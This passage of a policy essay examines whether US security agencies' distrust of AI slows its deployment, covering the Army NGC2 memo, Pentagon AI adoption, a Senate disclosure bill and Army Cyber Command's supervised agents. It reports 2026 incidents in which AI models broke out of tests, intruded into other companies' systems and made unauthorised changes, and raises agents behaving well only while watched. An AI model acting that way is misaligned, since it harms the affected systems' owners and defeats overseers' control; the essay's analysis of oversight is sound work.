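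Chiulli blamed haste as well as poor engineering, and wrote of "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* quotes the passage along with Chiulli's list of dangers, which begins with insider threats. The complaints are ones a security officer would make: no need-to-know, no monitoring and no vetting of what comes in. Distrust should therefore have had a good chance of stopping this system, if it can stop any.

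The Army repaired the prototype and continued with it. By early October its chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who supervised Chiulli, had said that the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing the system's vulnerabilities. Collins (2025) describes the risks as resolved. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Congress then considered withholding half of the programme's development money until it had proof that the system worked, The Washington Times (2025) reported that December. This would have restrained the programme, but its purpose was to test performance, and a network can work very well for its users while an enemy reads everything on it.

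In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril over Lockheed Martin to supply the network's shared data layer. At the end of July, after a large exercise in the Mojave Desert, it declared the system ready to scale. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that moving too slowly was a bigger risk to national security than moving too fast (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). In October Anduril announced a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, beginning with a corps that commands four divisions across the Pacific (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but GAO auditors found in August that it had no detailed schedule.

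Chiulli's memo may still have changed what soldiers received. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes a network where security teams examine every application before admitting it and scan software continuously. The Army has excluded suppliers that could not meet its security requirements. During recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated. Security agencies treat employees under suspicion in a similar way, but much more slowly.

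Most of this comes from Army officials who have an interest in defending the programme. They give more detail about screening software than about limiting what each user may open, the subject of Chiulli's first complaint. Convenience also weighed against tighter security. An early version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so commanders had the suppliers redesign it to let them log in once. The Army says other security controls remain in the background.

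Chiulli's objections also came with a list of fixes. Engineers know how to add a log, restrict access and scan code, so the Army could answer each complaint without giving up the system. An officer who suspects that a model is skewing its summaries has no such list. Retraining might help, but the officer could not be sure it had worked. The Army's response to Chiulli is therefore good evidence that agencies act on faults they can identify and fix, but weak evidence about how they would treat an opaque model that someone merely distrusts.

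### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and acted against real systems. OpenAI reported the intrusion into Hugging Face on 21 July, and Anthropic reported three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations on 30 July. Meta followed in early August, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A contractor had misconfigured one of Meta's tests, which gave the model internet access. The model found a weakness in another company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also cite an incident report from the British government's AI Security Institute and a WIRED article on an escape by a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

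Security agencies have long assumed that a trusted insider may one day turn on them, and several models did something similar within weeks. If distrust governs deployment, the effect should be visible in the months afterwards. Those months are a rough natural experiment, because an event from outside the agencies gave all of them a reason for suspicion at about the same time.

Most of the visible alarm came from outside the security agencies. Advocacy groups asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. No American security agency appears to have announced a ban, a pause or a new limit on AI agents in response. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models at the time, but for reasons that predated the incidents. That dispute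 was still going on in October, when a group of 17 asked an appeals court to reconsider its decision, as *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports.

The additions are much easier to find. On 31 August, less than six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which had offered only Google's Gemini. "We are moving at wartime speed," an official told Vincent (2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The same day, the Pentagon's chief information officer signed procedures for AI-assisted software development (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). In October the department began its pilot of AI in classification, and in November an official announced that every cybersecurity role would require AI training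 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*).

The Army, meanwhile, was buying AI agents for network defence. Its Project Griffin is to produce agents that use data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. One official involved worried about "a bunch of agents roaming around" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*) and wanted help installing them securely, because an enemy who attacked vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed than before. The official feared that an adversary would take over the agents, which is a different danger from agents exceeding their instructions without an enemy's help, as the laboratories' models had just done.

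These additions are weaker evidence against the fourth premise than they look. ChatGPT's version for the Pentagon handles sensitive but unclassified work such as planning and administration. It centres on chat, files and simple custom assistants, and officials promised to add more features in stages. The models that broke into other companies were working as agents with tools and a hacking task, and some of the laboratories' safeguards were off. An official could reasonably conclude that a drafting assistant on a government network was a different case. The Pentagon had also already said in December 2025 that more models would join GenAI.mil, and stopping a nearly finished project takes a stronger reason than declining to start one.

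Four months is also a short time for a government to write new rules. After the Manning disclosures, the US government took about two years to issue minimum standards for insider-threat programmes, even though the leak had embarrassed the whole government and the White House was pressing for change. A security agency that meant to restrict AI agents because of the summer's incidents might well still be drafting the rule.

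Restrictions could also exist in secret. An intelligence agency that disconnected its AI agents in August would have had good reason not to announce it, because rivals would learn which tools it had lost. The White House has also withheld information about its framework for evaluating advanced models. It finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August, but would not describe the contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The President ordered the framework on 2 June, before the incidents, so it was not a response to them. Semafor reports that the government is asking laboratories to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release. If companies comply, evaluators would have a month that the Pentagon's own timetable for new models does not allow. However, the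 framework is voluntary and focuses on cybersecurity.

The most direct official response to strange behaviour by models is the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill that Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed in October. According to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and any past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or took "unprompted autonomous actions". They would have to certify every 90 days that this information was still correct. They would also have to report security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of determining that it was serious.

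Banks presented the bill mainly as protection against adversaries who want to steal American technology, while Gillibrand raised concerns about the Pentagon deploying powerful AI without guardrails. The bill addresses both concerns, and it would cover a model's own conduct in a law named after insider threats. It would not close the gap that Shanahan and Reiner described. Companies would have the main duties and would be reporting on themselves, and an official who received an alarming report would still need the authority to act on it.

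### Why agencies use what they distrust

An agency that distrusts an AI system can still use it and check its reports, as intelligence services often do with human sources they doubt.

In an invented example, a doubtful source delivers 100 reports, 90 right and 10 wrong. Each right report is worth one unit to the service, and each wrong one it believes sets it back 15 units. Checking all the reports uses up 20 units.

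| What the service does | Value of right reports | Loss from wrong reports it believes | Cost of checking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Believes everything | 90 | 150 | 0 | −60 |
| Checks, and catches 8 of the 10 errors | 90 | 30 | 20 | +40 |
| Checks, and catches 2 of the 10 errors | 90 | 120 | 20 | −50 |

The source is equally unreliable in every row, so the decision to keep it depends on how good the service's checks are. A service should keep the source if its checks catch at least six errors and drop it otherwise.

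Distrust of AI may not keep security agencies from deploying it. These agencies have monitoring staff, access controls and people trained to doubt what they read. If these safeguards work on models, an agency can safely deploy a system that a hospital without them should refuse. A counterintelligence culture could therefore make an organisation both the first to distrust AI and the first to deploy it. If the safeguards work badly, as research on monitoring gives some reason to fear, the agency may be worse off than if it had refused the system, and may wrongly believe it has been careful.

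Guarded use also suits officials who have orders to move fast. Refusing a model would defy those orders, but an officer who approves it with a log, a human reviewer and access to a limited set of files can claim to have followed them and taken doubts about the model seriously.

The practitioners' answers suggest the same. Of the 42 who answered the survey's cybersecurity questions, 88 per cent expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains to cyber defence. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and 28 per cent were somewhat confident. People who hold both opinions are unlikely to ban the technology or to use it without restrictions. In the full sample, only 10 per cent wanted developers to prioritise general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. Many more preferred a general system with little autonomy,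 or a highly autonomous one with a narrow purpose.

Officials do refuse to deploy AI where one missed error would be intolerable. In the example, if a wrong report caused a loss of 1,000 units, checks that caught nine errors in ten would still leave the service with a large net loss. Shanahan and Reiner write that American policy has kept AI away from the decision to launch nuclear weapons, partly because military AI has failed where the stakes were highest. Of the respondents, 96 per cent wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a ban on AI making launch or detonation decisions.

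Even in the nuclear field, the refusal is narrow. AI is spreading through the systems that detect attacks and advise commanders, and the committee left out a separate proposal to keep it out of nuclear targeting. A human could follow the rule and still decide on a launch because of a machine's mistaken warning.

The best-described example of guarded use is at Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build AI agents for particular jobs, such as analysing data. The agents first work in a sandbox. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain them, and the command has let the agents onto the Army's part of the Pentagon's network "over time", according to Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*. The task force has since planned a cyber protection team made up entirely of agents.

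"We're treating each one of these agents just like a human operator," the commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October. Few officials have stated more clearly the second premise, that habits for managing people carry over to models. But Eubank is comparing the agents, which he calls "basic", to a beginner who needs supervision. A counterintelligence officer would also want to know whether a capable agent was behaving well only because somebody was watching. Eubank's guardrails are based on what people have learned about running, defending and attacking networks, and the command intends to reduce them step by step as the agents improve.

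Eubank said that so far none of the agents had strayed, and credited the command's "tight framework". The agents' narrow jobs and close supervision make a clean record more likely, but also less informative about what they would do with more freedom. The summer's incidents are a warning for this approach because the laboratories were also keeping their models inside test environments, and the barriers failed. In Meta's case, a contractor set up the test incorrectly, which could happen at any organisation that relies on a sandbox.

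Guarded use is also harder with an AI agent than with an informant, because an agent that defends a network has to see the network and have some power to change it.

Checking agents also takes staff. Task Force Lexington began with nearly a dozen civilians and service members. Mark Gorak, a Pentagon official responsible for the cyber workforce, said in November that the department was 24,000 people short in a workforce of about 240,000. The shortage is a strong reason to hand more work to agents, but it also limits how many staff can check them.
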